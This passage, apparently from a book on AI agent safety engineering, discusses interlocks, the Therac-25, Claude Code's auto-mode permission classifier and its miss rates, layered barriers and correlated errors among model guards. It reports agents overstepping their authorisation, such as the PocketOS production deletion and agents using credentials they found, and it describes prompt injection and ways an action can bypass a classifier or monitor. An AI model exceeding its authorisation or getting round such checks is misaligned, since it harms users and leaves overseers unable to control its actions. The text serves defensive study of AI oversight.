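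There is less evidence that the extra work is worthwhile than STPA's reputation suggests. The *STPA Primer* claims that STPA finds every cause that other techniques find and more, while *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, which also promotes STPA, describes scientific comparisons with traditional tools as only beginning. For advanced AI, Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, found that STPA can identify causes that unstructured analysis may miss. Unstructured analysis is a modest standard to beat, but the comparison is relevant because AI companies do not describe any structured method of their own in detail.

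Finally, STPA does not assign probabilities to what it finds. Carlucci and colleagues declined even to rank their hazards, because the companies hold the necessary data on incidents and workloads, and numbers produced without that data would look more reliable than they were. That was sensible, but it leaves a small company without help in setting priorities. PocketOS could have learned from STPA that it needed narrower tokens, separate backups and a delay on deletion, but not which of them to pay for first.

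## Interlocks that block an action until conditions hold

The hazard analysis of PocketOS produced a constraint that someone other than the agent must approve any deletion of production data. This constraint has no effect without an interlock that blocks the deletion until that approval is given. Engineers fitted interlocks to machines long before language models had access to databases, and those older cases show which details matter.

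### The parts of an interlock

A microwave oven will not heat with its door open. A switch behind the latch senses whether the door is shut, and the oven may heat only while something presses the switch. The switch sits in the circuit that supplies the power, so opening the door stops the heating whatever the oven's software is doing. If the switch's spring snaps or a wire comes loose, the circuit stays open and the oven stops working, which is inconvenient but safe. Contacts that weld together would keep the switch closed even with the door open, so ovens have more than one switch.

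An interlock on PocketOS's database would have the same parts. The sensed condition would be a person's approval, the logic would check that the approval names this volume, and the blocked action would be the deletion. The designer must also choose a default for when the approval system is down or gives an invalid response. Here the deletion should wait, because few deletions are urgent. But refusing to act is not always the safe default, since an interlock that disabled a car's brakes whenever a sensor failed would cause accidents.

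A working interlock can still fail to protect a system if it senses a stand-in for the condition that matters, as the valve light at Three Mile Island did. It can also fail if the action can be taken by a route that bypasses it. Railway, for example, enforced its 48-hour delay on the website but not in the API. If an interlock blocks harmless actions too often, its users will look for a way to turn it off.

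### What the Therac-25 lost with its hardware interlocks

The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), gave six patients massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987. Three of them died from the overdose or its complications. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs the events from lawsuits and regulators' files.

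The machine could treat a patient with electrons or with X-rays. X-rays required a beam current about 100 times greater, because the filter that evened out the X-rays also absorbed most of them. A turntable rotated the right equipment into the beam for each mode. The main hazard was therefore that the high-current beam could turn on while the turntable was in the wrong position.

The Therac-20, an earlier model, had protective circuits and mechanical interlocks that worked independently of its computer. AECL decided not to duplicate all of them on the Therac-25 and relied on software checks instead. AECL's 1983 safety analysis excluded programming errors. In it, AECL set the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at 1 in 100 billion, without justification.

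In March 1986 an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-rays instead of "e" for electrons and corrected it within a few seconds. The software was still setting the machine's magnets, which took about eight seconds, and it did not register changes made during most of that time. A separate part of the program registered the correction and moved the turntable. This left the beam set for X-rays and the turntable positioned for electrons, and no check compared the two. The doctors had prescribed 180 rads. Later simulations suggest that the patient received 16,500 to 25,000 in less than a second, and he died five months later. Three weeks after his accident, the same operator made the same quick correction with another patient, who also died.

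The Therac-20 contained the same software error. At the University of Chicago, where students learned on a Therac-20, fuses blew and breakers tripped up to three times a week whenever a new class started, then the problem stopped for months. After hearing about the accidents in Tyler, Texas, Frank Borger, a physicist at the university, found that the students' unusual ways of editing the settings triggered the bug. It had killed patients in Texas, but it only blew fuses in Chicago because the protective circuits kept the beam from turning on. Those circuits also hid the bug for years, because nobody asked why they kept tripping. An interlock that trips repeatedly indicates a fault somewhere else, and someone should investigate it.

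The Therac-25's own monitoring could register an overdose as an underdose. In Tyler, the radiation was too intense for the chambers that measured the dose, and the console showed a dose that was far too low. It displayed "Malfunction 54", which the manual did not explain, and the machine paused the treatment. The operator pressed "P" for "proceed", as she usually did after a pause, and the machine fired again as the patient was getting up to find help.

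Pressing "P" overrode the pause without requiring any check, so the pause only resembled an interlock. An operator could press the key five times before the machine required a full reset. At a clinic in Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, an operator had pressed it four times while the display showed "no dose". Such stops were routine. A therapist at another clinic reported an average of 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. The Tyler operator testified that her instructors had told her about "so many safety mechanisms" that she thought an overdose was virtually impossible. After the Hamilton incident, Canadian regulators asked AECL to have the machine end treatment when these malfunctions occurred and to add an independent check on the turntable. AECL reduced the number of retries from five to three but did not add the check at that time.

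In January 1987, a different bug bypassed a different software check at a hospital in Yakima, Washington. The beam came on while the turntable was in the aiming position, where the beam should be off. Fixing the Tyler bug would not have saved this patient, which supports Leveson and Turner's view that fixing individual bugs does not make a system safe. AECL later added a circuit that shut off the beam after a single pulse of excessive radiation. The old software check had waited for three high readings in a row, which took 300 milliseconds. Leveson and Turner point out that the new circuit protected against a wide range of undiscovered errors because it worked independently of the software.

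The circuit was valuable because it measured the radiation itself and kept working when the main program was wrong, not because it was hardware. A hardware backup can lose that advantage if software controls it. Leveson observed in *The Therac-25*, a retrospective written 30 years later, that software often controls the hardware backups engineers still use.

### Enforced rules and instructions in a prompt

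An instruction such as "never delete production data" states a condition but, unlike an interlock, has no mechanism to enforce it. The model has to recognise that the condition applies and then comply, and if it fails at either step, nothing blocks the action. In the documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, Anthropic explains that instructions affect what the model tries to do, while permission rules determine what the surrounding program lets it do.

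A model can misread an instruction or apply it too narrowly, as PocketOS's agent arguably did with its rule about git commands. It can also lose an instruction during compaction, when the program replaces older messages with a summary because the conversation has grown too long for the model to process. The summary may omit an earlier instruction such as "don't push". For a firm guarantee, Anthropic tells users to write a deny rule, which the program stores outside the conversation and applies in every mode.

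A deny rule matches the text of a command, so it stops the commands its author thought of, but a different command may have the same effect. This gap is a specification fault, the kind of error that Leveson and Turner find behind most computer-related accidents. The rule is stronger the closer it is to the thing it protects. For example, if Railway's API refuses to delete a volume without approval, the agent can't get around the rule by phrasing the request differently.

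Instructions are still worth writing. They reduce how often the agent attempts something harmful, and the interlock then has fewer attempts to catch.

### The Model Hardware Standard

The same distinction applies when agents operate machines. *Anthropic makes first move into physical AI* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic released a research preview of the Model Hardware Standard on 27 August 2026. The standard is a shared specification that lets any AI model operate devices such as microscopes, robot arms and liquid handlers (which move small volumes of fluid around a laboratory).

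Each device has a *driver*, software that translates between the computer and the machine. The driver accepts simple commands to read a value, such as a temperature, or write one. Users can add, in plain language, facts that are not in the code, such as a robot arm's weight. According to Anthropic, the driver then produces a reference file for the agent that lists what the device can measure, what the agent can adjust and "what safety limits will be enforced". In an example from The Next Web's *Anthropic tests a new standard for Claude*, a vendor limits the speeds and angles at which an AI may move a heavy arm.

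The limit is an interlock if the driver or the device rejects commands that exceed it, but only an instruction if the agent just reads about it in a file. The announcement's wording suggests enforcement, but it does not explain which component enforces the limit or what happens when that component fails. The location of the check matters because agents can save a series of commands as a script. Claude, for instance, learned to align a laser by trial and error and then wrote a script that aligned it without the model reasoning at each step. Once such a script is running, only a check in the driver or the device can stop an out-of-range command.

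Limits on single devices cannot cover every hazard. A robot arm and a liquid handler could each stay within its own limits and still collide while one passes a plate to the other. To prevent that, an interlock would have to sense the positions of both.

The announcement does not mention emergency stops. Unlike an interlock, an emergency stop ends an action that has already begun, but the Therac-25 suggests that neither should depend only on software. A stop command sent through the agent or the driver works only if that software works, so a laboratory would still need a button that cuts the machine's power directly. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's physical reasoning needs expert oversight. Researchers at the biotechnology company Genentech had to explain to Claude that errors caused by foam in the protein samples were physical failures, not software bugs.

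### How Claude Code's auto mode decides

Both Anthropic and outsiders have measured the error rates of auto mode, an interlock in Claude Code. Originally, Claude Code asked the user before it ran a command or modified a file. Users approved 93% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and many developed *approval fatigue*, where they stopped paying close attention to what they were approving. Some turned the requests off. Auto mode gives the decision to a *classifier*, a second AI model that judges an action before it runs.

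Anthropic lists four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action:

- *Overeager behaviour*: the agent understands the goal and tries to help, but goes beyond what the user authorised, for instance by using a credential it happened to find.
- *Honest mistakes*: the agent misjudges how much an action will affect, for instance by treating a shared resource as a test copy.
- *Prompt injection*: instructions hidden in a file or web page redirect the agent.
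- *A misaligned model*: the agent pursues a goal of its own, which Anthropic wrote at the time that it did not see in practice.

The PocketOS deletion combined overeager behaviour with an honest mistake. Anthropic tuned the classifier mainly to those two causes, using cases from its incident log in which agents had deleted remote code branches after misreading a request and had attempted changes to a production database. An interlock, however, blocks the same deletion whether the agent was confused or hijacked.

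Auto mode sorts actions into three tiers. Tier 1 contains actions that cannot change anything, such as reading and searching files, plus whatever the user has specifically allowed. Tier 2 contains edits to files inside the project, which run without review because developers can inspect and reverse them with version control. Everything else, including shell commands and requests to outside services, is in Tier 3 and goes to the classifier. PocketOS's agent used a different coding tool, but in auto mode its web request to Railway would have been in Tier 3.

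The classifier first runs a fast filter that answers only yes or no and leans towards blocking. If the filter flags an action, the model examines the same material again, reasoning step by step, and makes the final decision. Under its instructions, anything the agent chose for itself counts as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. A request to "clean up my branches" therefore does not authorise deleting a whole batch of them.

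Anthropic deliberately gives the classifier only the user's messages and the agent's commands. It withholds the agent's explanations, which might mislead the classifier, and the output of tools, which might contain an attacker's instructions. This protects the interlock from manipulation but makes it less able to check whether its condition holds. For example, if the agent cancels "job abc123", the classifier may be unable to determine whose job that is.

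When the classifier blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and an instruction to find a safer approach. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and asks the user. Anthropic measured that 0.4% of harmless calls are blocked. If those blocks were independent, a given run of three harmless calls would be blocked about once in 16 million times (0.004³). Three blocks in a row therefore nearly always mean a persistent problem, either an agent that keeps trying something dangerous or a classifier that lacks some fact about the company's systems. Reaching 20 blocks by chance would take about 5,000 harmless calls.

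Auto mode originally ended the run when it reached these limits and nobody was present to ask. Anthropic's documentation from November 2026 describes a weaker rule, in which the blocked action does not run but the agent keeps working. Each block is as strict as before, but a person no longer has to look at why the blocks keep happening.

If the classifier returns no verdict, the program denies the action. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, found a drawback of this default while testing whether a stronger model would make a better classifier. They resubmitted recorded actions to Claude Opus 5.5, which refused all 197 requests for step-by-step review. Missed actions fell from 10 of 24 to 1 of 24, entirely because of the refusals. In a separate set of 224 legitimate actions, the number blocked rose from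 23 to 134. The default was safe, but few developers would keep using a tool that blocked more than half of their legitimate actions.

### How often the classifier is wrong

A classifier produces a *false positive* when it blocks a harmless action, and a *miss*, or false negative, when it allows a dangerous one. Anthropic measured false positives on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, and misses on 52 real overeager actions that employees had refused or that someone had flagged afterwards.

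| Stage | Harmless calls blocked | Overeager actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

Suppose an agent makes 10,000 calls and 50 of them are dangerous. With both stages, the classifier misses 17% of the 50, so eight or nine dangerous calls run. It also blocks 0.4% of the 9,950 harmless calls, or about 40, so about half of its roughly 81 blocks are correct. The fast filter alone would let only three dangerous calls through, but it would block about 846 harmless ones. Adding the reasoning stage therefore blocks about 800 fewer harmless calls but lets about five more dangerous ones run, and whether that is an improvement depends on what those five calls do.

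The share of blocks that are correct falls sharply when dangerous calls are rare. If only five of the 10,000 calls were dangerous, the classifier would block about four of them along with the same 40 harmless calls, so fewer than one block in ten would be correct. A user could easily learn to ignore the blocks.

Fifty-two actions is a small sample. A miss rate of 17% corresponds to about nine of them, and chance alone could have made that number rather higher or lower. A standard way to express the uncertainty is the Wilson interval. With *p* = 9/52, *n* = 52 and *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its limits are

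(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*),

which gives roughly 9% to 30%. In the example, anywhere from 5 to 15 of the 50 dangerous calls would run. The interval allows only for chance. It does not allow for dangerous actions that no employee noticed, which could not have entered the sample and may be the hardest to catch.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had correctly identified the danger but wrongly decided that the user had consented. One user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR", a set of proposed code changes, and the classifier accepted this as permission to overwrite the code's shared history. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions, but the drawbacks of each change outweighed its benefits. Anthropic calls auto mode a substantial improvement for people who had switched off all checks, and arguably a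 step backwards for people who carefully review every action.

### Whether people do better

Few people seem to review every action carefully. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that the share of requests users approved had reached 97%, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks turned off.

To compare people with the classifier, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company, who knew only that it was a coding study. In each session, Anthropic changed the text of one permission request to a clearly dangerous command, which did not run even if the tester approved it. The testers refused 143 of the commands, or 13.6%, while auto mode blocked 937, or 89%. Testers refused about 17% of the commands shown early in a session but only about 5% of those shown after 50 or more requests. The classifier's rate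 did not change with session length.

The classifier blocked 137 of the 143 commands that the testers refused, and another 800 that they approved. The testers caught only six commands that the classifier allowed, and 110 got past both. Requiring approval from both the classifier and the tired testers would have raised the share of commands blocked only slightly, from the classifier's 89.0% to 89.6%.

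Anthropic ran this comparison on its own product and used it to justify making auto mode the default. The testers worked in a test environment, where a careless approval could not destroy anything they cared about, and the results do not include how many harmless commands each side would have blocked. But the difference between 14% and 89% is too large for these weaknesses to explain easily, at least for plainly dangerous commands. In an independent comment, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepts that constant approval requests do not produce safe behaviour, but points out that 11% of the dangerous commands would still have run.

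Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode, possibly to suit the task.

People can still review an agent's work. When Claude Code presents a whole plan for approval, users reject 39% of plans, compared with 3% of individual requests. Plans arrive rarely and contain enough context to judge. By contrast, Therac-25 operators saw dozens of cryptic messages on a bad day. A designer who wants a person in the interlock should ask them to make only a few important decisions and give them the facts they need.

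### The stress test on ambiguous requests

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode independently in *Measuring the Permission Gate* and got much worse results. They wrote 128 requests for routine maintenance, such as cancelling old computing jobs or deleting stale files, and deliberately left unclear what the agent could act on. One request was "cancel my stale job for ticket 4812", in an environment where similar jobs belonged to other people. A reference answer for each request listed the permitted targets.

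The agent attempted 253 actions that would change something, and 142 of them had at least one target outside the permitted set. Auto mode allowed 115 of the 142, or 81% (95% confidence interval 74% to 87%). It also blocked 20% of the permitted actions. The agent completed 32.8% of the tasks safely in auto mode and 29.7% with no checks, so the interlock made little difference on these requests.

Part of the gap between 81% and Anthropic's 17% comes from actions the classifier never reviewed. Ninety-three of the 253 actions were edits to files inside the project, which Tier 2 allows automatically. In this test, some of those files recorded which jobs and stored objects existed, so editing one had the same effect as running a delete command. The agent edited them because it could not find the command it expected, not because it was trying to avoid the classifier. As with Railway's unprotected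 API, the flaw was a route to the action that bypassed the interlock. This flaw accounts for 51 of the 115 misses.

The classifier still missed 70% of the actions it did review. Ji and colleagues attribute this to the workload and warn against comparing either figure directly with Anthropic's. In their test, permitted and forbidden targets had nearly identical names, whereas employees had noticed most of the actions in Anthropic's sample because something was visibly wrong. Anthropic's 17% estimates how the classifier performs on accidents that people recognise in everyday work, while the 81% shows how it performs when the boundary between permitted and forbidden targets is hard to find.

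The request may not have stated the boundary. In November, Yang and colleagues ran the same tasks on newer versions of Claude Code and two competitors, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. The three products' classifiers missed between 54% and 93% of the forbidden actions. But 132 of the 143 forbidden actions broke rules that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent's tools had returned. For example, a user might ask the agent to remove old files from a range of tickets without saying whose files, while the reference answer permitted removing only the user's own, a limit that even a careful human reviewer could not have known.

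Even so, the classifier was partly at fault. Its instructions treat whatever the agent chooses for itself as unauthorised, so by Anthropic's standard it should have blocked a guess about whose files to delete. But blocking such guesses consistently would also have blocked many permitted actions that looked the same, and no logic could have separated the two groups without the missing information that distinguishes them.

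Yang and colleagues then added to each request one sentence stating which environment, owner and component the agent could touch. When they resubmitted the same recorded actions, both kinds of error fell sharply.

| Test of Claude Code's auto mode | Dangerous or forbidden actions | Missed | Harmless or permitted actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, real overeager actions | 52 | 17% | 0.4% (separate sample) |
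| Anthropic, planted commands | 1,053 | 11% | Not reported |
| Ji and colleagues, all actions | 142 | 81% | 20% |
| Ji and colleagues, reviewed actions only | 91 | 70% | 32% |
| Yang and colleagues, original requests | 24 | 67% | 42% |
| Yang and colleagues, scope stated | 24 | 8% | 2% |

The rows for Yang and colleagues are based on only 24 forbidden actions. Over three rounds of decisions on the same actions and original requests, the classifier missed 13, 10 and 16 of them. Some variation is normal for a language model, though it would be unacceptable in a door switch. If the classifier blocks a dangerous command in one test, that does not guarantee it will block the command next time.

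The added sentence also changed the agents' behaviour. When all three agents repeated the tasks with the scope stated, none attempted a forbidden action in 384 runs. The instruction in the prompt prevented more harm here than the interlock had. However, the sentences came from the reference answers, so they were always complete and correct. A developer in a hurry would sometimes leave out the condition that mattered, and Yang and colleagues did not test incomplete or incorrect sentences.

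A classifier given the rule that the agent may cancel only Alex's jobs still needs to find out whose job the agent is about to cancel. Using a common procedure with several models, Yang and colleagues found that classifiers missed 60% of forbidden job cancellations when they had the rule but not the output of earlier commands, and 4% when they had both. Anthropic withholds that output to guard against prompt injection, which makes this kind of accident harder to catch. Claude Code's designers could reduce the conflict between preventing attacks and catching accidents by having the program look up a few trusted facts itself. It already checks the state of the repository before commands that would discard unsaved work, and passes the result to the classifier.

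The logic can fail too. Codex rates how well the user has authorised an action and how much harm it could do. When the scope was stated, it gave 76 of 84 forbidden actions a low authorisation rating. It blocked all 46 of those that it also rated high-risk, but approved 16 of the 30 that it rated medium-risk, usually because it judged the effect to be small or reversible. Codex correctly recognised that these actions were poorly authorised, but treated that as one consideration among several. To work as an interlock, it would have to block any action with a low authorisation rating, however small the expected harm.

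## Layers of barriers and why independence matters

Auto mode's classifier missed 17% of the overeager actions in Anthropic's sample, so it isn't enough on its own to protect a production database. The usual remedy is to add more *barriers*. A barrier is anything that stops or weakens the path from a hazard to a loss, such as an interlock, a narrowly scoped token, a waiting period or a backup. Extra barriers can make a loss a thousand times rarer or hardly rarer at all, depending on whether they fail together.

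The psychologist James Reason compared barriers to slices of Swiss cheese. Every slice has holes, which open and close at random. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* explains that a hazard reaches a hospital patient only when the holes in all the slices line up. Reason attributed some holes to *active failures*, which are errors and rule violations by people doing the work, and others to *latent failures*, such as poor management decisions or flawed designs. At PocketOS, the agent's deletion request resembled an active failure, while the overly powerful token and the backups that became unavailable with the volume were latent failures.

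### Which barriers count

Reason's picture does not show how many barriers are enough. Chemical engineers work this out with *layer-of-protection analysis* (LOPA). According to the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE), several companies had developed the method before attendees at a 1997 conference agreed that it needed a handbook, which appeared in 2001.

The analyst takes one cause and one consequence at a time and lists the safeguards between them. AIChE's *LOPA* gives three conditions for a safeguard to count as a layer. It must be effective, meaning it prevents the consequence whenever it works as designed. It must be independent of the cause and of the other layers' components. It must also be auditable, meaning somebody can check that it works.

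Suppose the cause is an agent's mistaken request to delete PocketOS's production volume, and the consequence is the loss of the company's data.

| Safeguard | Effective | Independent | Auditable |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rule in the agent's instructions | Sometimes | No, the agent that makes the mistake also applies the rule | Only through repeated trials |
| Backups stored with the volume | No, they become unavailable with it | No, the same request affects both | Yes |
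| A 48-hour delay in the API | Yes, if staff notice in time | Yes, if the agent cannot cancel it | Yes, by deleting a test volume |
| A recent copy held by another company | Yes | Yes, if the agent has no access to it | Yes, by restoring it |

Whether a safeguard counts as a layer depends on the cause of the failure. If a faulty software update had corrupted the bookings, the backups stored with the volume could have counted, because the update would not have affected them. Primatech, a process-safety consultancy, warns that analysts often misjudge which scenarios a safeguard qualifies in. *Is It Really an Independent Protection Layer?* reports frequent confusion about the qualifying conditions after more than 15 years of practice, so a software company that borrows the method should expect to make the same mistakes.

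### Multiplying the miss rates

If three barriers are independent and miss 10%, 10% and 1% of harmful actions, the chance that all three miss the same one is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001.

Suppose agents attempt 1,000 harmful deletions a year across a hosting company's customers. On average, the three barriers would let one through every ten years, while the first two alone would let ten through every year.

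The general rule for two barriers A and B is

P(both miss) = P(A misses) × P(B misses, given that A missed).

Multiplying the two overall miss rates gives the correct combined miss rate only if B catches the same share of the actions A missed as of the actions A caught. B often does worse on the missed actions, because whatever made them hard for A to recognise also makes them hard for B.

In Anthropic's comparison of paid testers with auto mode, the classifier missed 11% of the planted commands overall. It missed 4% of those the testers had refused and 12% of those they had approved. If the two barriers had failed independently, about 100 of the 1,053 commands would have got past both, and 110 did. The barriers were therefore nearly independent, probably because the testers approved commands out of fatigue and not because the commands looked harmless.

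Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, compare safety techniques that fail independently with ones that always fail together. If ten techniques each fail with probability 0.1 and their failures are independent, all ten fail together with probability 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. If they always fail under the same conditions, that probability is 0.1, so using all ten is no safer than using one.

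### Adding a common cause

Most real barriers lie between these extremes. A *common-cause failure* is the failure of several barriers at once from one shared cause. Engineers usually estimate its effect with the *beta-factor model*, which splits each barrier's failures into an independent fraction and a shared fraction, β. PTC's *Beta Factor Model*, a documentation page for reliability software, states the central assumption that every component in the group fails when the common cause occurs.

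Take two similar guards that each miss 10% of harmful actions. (A *guard* is a barrier outside the AI model that checks its outputs or actions while the system runs.) If 20% of the misses are shared, then *q* = 0.1 and β = 0.2, and

P(both miss) ≈ β*q* + ((1 − β)*q*)² = 0.02 + 0.08² = 0.0264.

The guards fail together about 2.6% of the time, whereas multiplying their individual failure rates, which assumes independence, gives 1%. Failures with a shared cause account for 2 of the 2.6 percentage points, and PTC's basic version of the model leaves out the remaining 0.6 points.

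A third guard of the same kind would reduce the figure only to 0.02 + 0.08³, or about 2.05%. Without a common cause, it would have reduced the figure from 1% to 0.1%. Adding more similar guards can't bring the figure below 2%, so at that point an engineer should look for the shared cause instead.

A shared cause of failure for two AI guards might be an ambiguous request, a fact that neither guard can see, similar training data or a server that runs both. Nobody has established standard values of β for such guards, and an engineer who estimates it from accidents alone may set it too low. *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, by Rausand and Lundteigen, compares several industries' definitions. The nuclear industry's definition includes any case where a shared cause disables two components at about the same time, whereas the functional safety standard IEC 61508 requires the whole system to fail. The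 nuclear definition suits AI guards better because engineers can find a common cause when two guards miss the same test case, before anyone is hurt.

### When somebody looks for the holes

This arithmetic treats failures as chance events. The holes in Reason's slices open and close at random, and *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* notes that his model emphasises randomness rather than deliberate action.

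Qi and colleagues point out that a failure that users trigger by accident once in a million times might be one that an attacker can exploit every time. Suppose a certain odd phrase gets a harmful command past all three barriers in the earlier example, and ordinary users write it once in a million requests. That figure measures only how often people stumble on the phrase, not how hard it is to find or what happens once somebody publishes it.

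An attacker who knows no such phrase can still get through by trying many times. If each attempt has an independent 0.0001 chance of success, the probability that at least one of 10,000 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. A program can make that many attempts in an afternoon unless something limits it.

The two kinds of risk also lead to different design problems. A safety engineer tries to reduce the average harm *L* over the situations *x* that the system will probably meet, which follow some distribution *D*. A security engineer tries to reduce the greatest harm that any input in the attacker's reach, *A*, could cause. If θ stands for the choices that the designer controls, the two problems are

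safety: choose θ to minimise the average of *L*(θ, *x*) for *x* drawn from *D*;

security: choose θ to minimise the maximum of *L*(θ, *x*) over all *x* in *A*.

This is the main reason safety figures do not carry over to security. A barrier that stops 99.99% of accidents may, like Alice's checksum, stop no competent attacker. The figure is still valid for accidents, as long as the barrier is used in situations like those in which engineers measured it. Qi and colleagues accept that even then, an event nobody has seen before can occasionally occur.

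Layers help against attackers because an attacker must get through all of them. The evidence that they work is how much skill, time and access this takes. Layers are independent if no single weakness opens several of them. PocketOS's layers were not independent, because anyone who held its token could remove the volume and make its backups unavailable with one request.

### Knight and Leveson's experiment

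Engineers once hoped to get independent failures from *N-version programming*, in which separate teams each write a program from the same specification, all the versions run in parallel, and the system uses the majority's answer. If each version fails on one in 1,000 inputs and the failures are independent, two given versions fail together on one in a million.

In the mid-1980s, Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They asked 27 students at two universities to write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor, and told them not to discuss it with one another. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of another program they trusted.

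Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right more than 99.9% of the time. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates from their separate failure rates that, if failures were independent, two or more programs would fail on the same input about 127 times. This actually happened on 1,255 inputs, about 100 standard deviations above the prediction, and on two of those inputs eight programs failed at once.

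The students had not copied from each other, and programs from different universities also failed on the same inputs. Some students had made the same geometry mistakes. Four assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles gives the same result as comparing the angles, which is false when a computer rounds its numbers. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so different people go wrong in the same places. They did not blame the specification, which an earlier experiment had helped them correct.

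The experiment covered one problem and programs of at most 1,004 lines, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. Knight and Leveson concluded only that N-version programming may be less reliable than calculations that assume independence predict, not that it is useless. Some supporters of the method attacked the study, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of misstating what it had done.

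Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming that software versions fail independently when the required failure rate is extremely low, as it is for the most critical systems. To confirm that two versions fail together less than once in a billion runs, testers would need billions of runs.

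### The same experiment with coding agents

AI has made it cheap to produce many versions of a program. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave Knight and Leveson's specification to five coding tools running 23 models and asked for versions in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed all 200 tests. On a million inputs, two or more programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if their failures were independent.

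One mistake caused most of these failures. The specification asks whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, which depends on the smallest circle that encloses them. Many programs instead computed the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much larger. The mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs from several vendors' tools.

Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 inputs for single programs to 131 for majority votes among three. Ron and colleagues call this the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with agents is useful. However, one bad program with 10,469 failures raised the single-program average, which would have been about 173 without it. Voting easily removed that program's errors because few other programs shared them. The worst groups of three still failed on 419 inputs, because a majority vote cannot correct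 a mistake that two of the three programs make.

### How often language models make the same mistake

The agents' programs shared errors partly because they solved the same hard problem. Models may also resemble one another more than people do. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random choice among the three wrong answers.

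Models from the same company, or with the same architecture, agreed more often on wrong answers. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. If a developer replaces two mediocre guards with two excellent ones, each may therefore catch the other's mistakes less often.

Two narrower tests also found correlated errors. On questions about Colombian law, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three companies' models on 568 questions. It cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. The figures for the models measure different things, so they don't show which task has more correlated errors, but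 both are well above what independent errors would produce.

Larger panels gain little. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families how pairs of sentences relate, for instance whether one follows from the other, and took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. The number of independent votes that a panel of *k* judges is worth is roughly

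*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ),

where φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. With *k* = 9 and φ = 0.391, the panel was worth 2.2 votes. Even an unlimited number of such judges would be worth only 1/0.391, or about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independence predicts fewer than one. Some items were ambiguous, but differences in difficulty explained only 7% of the panel's shortfall in accuracy.

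Correlations between pairs can also understate how often a whole group fails together. If three guards each miss half of all harmful actions, and any two both miss a quarter, every pair looks independent, but all three could miss the same action anywhere from never to a quarter of the time. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proved the general point and measured the effect on 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 failed on the same 5.2% of mathematics problems, compared with about 2.3% predicted from pairwise correlations. The 5.2% is only 17 problems, so the true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 8%.

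A panel's accuracy also depends on how it combines its votes. On the Colombian questions, a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of questions. A panel of guards can instead let any one guard block an action, so that a harmful action gets through only when every guard misses it. This rule causes more false alarms. Nine guards that each block 0.4% of harmless actions could together block as many as 3.6%.

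### One model guarding another

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied the simplest case of one model checking another, in which two models judge the same true and false claims. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the rates at which they accept false claims, and ρ is the correlation between these errors, then

P(both accept a false claim) = *p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

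The first term is the result under independence, and the second is the penalty for shared errors. Many developers try to reduce the penalty by choosing a guard from a different model family. In one set of tests, Gorbett and colleagues read each model's verdict from its internal activity and found that mixing families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but joint errors fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. When they read the activity another way, joint errors were slightly more common across families than within them.

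The formula shows why the benefit is small. The next table applies it to two guards with equal miss rates.

| Correlation between the guards' misses | Both miss, if each misses 10% | Both miss, if each misses 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 1.0% | 0.25% |
| 0.26 (different families) | 3.3% | 1.5% |
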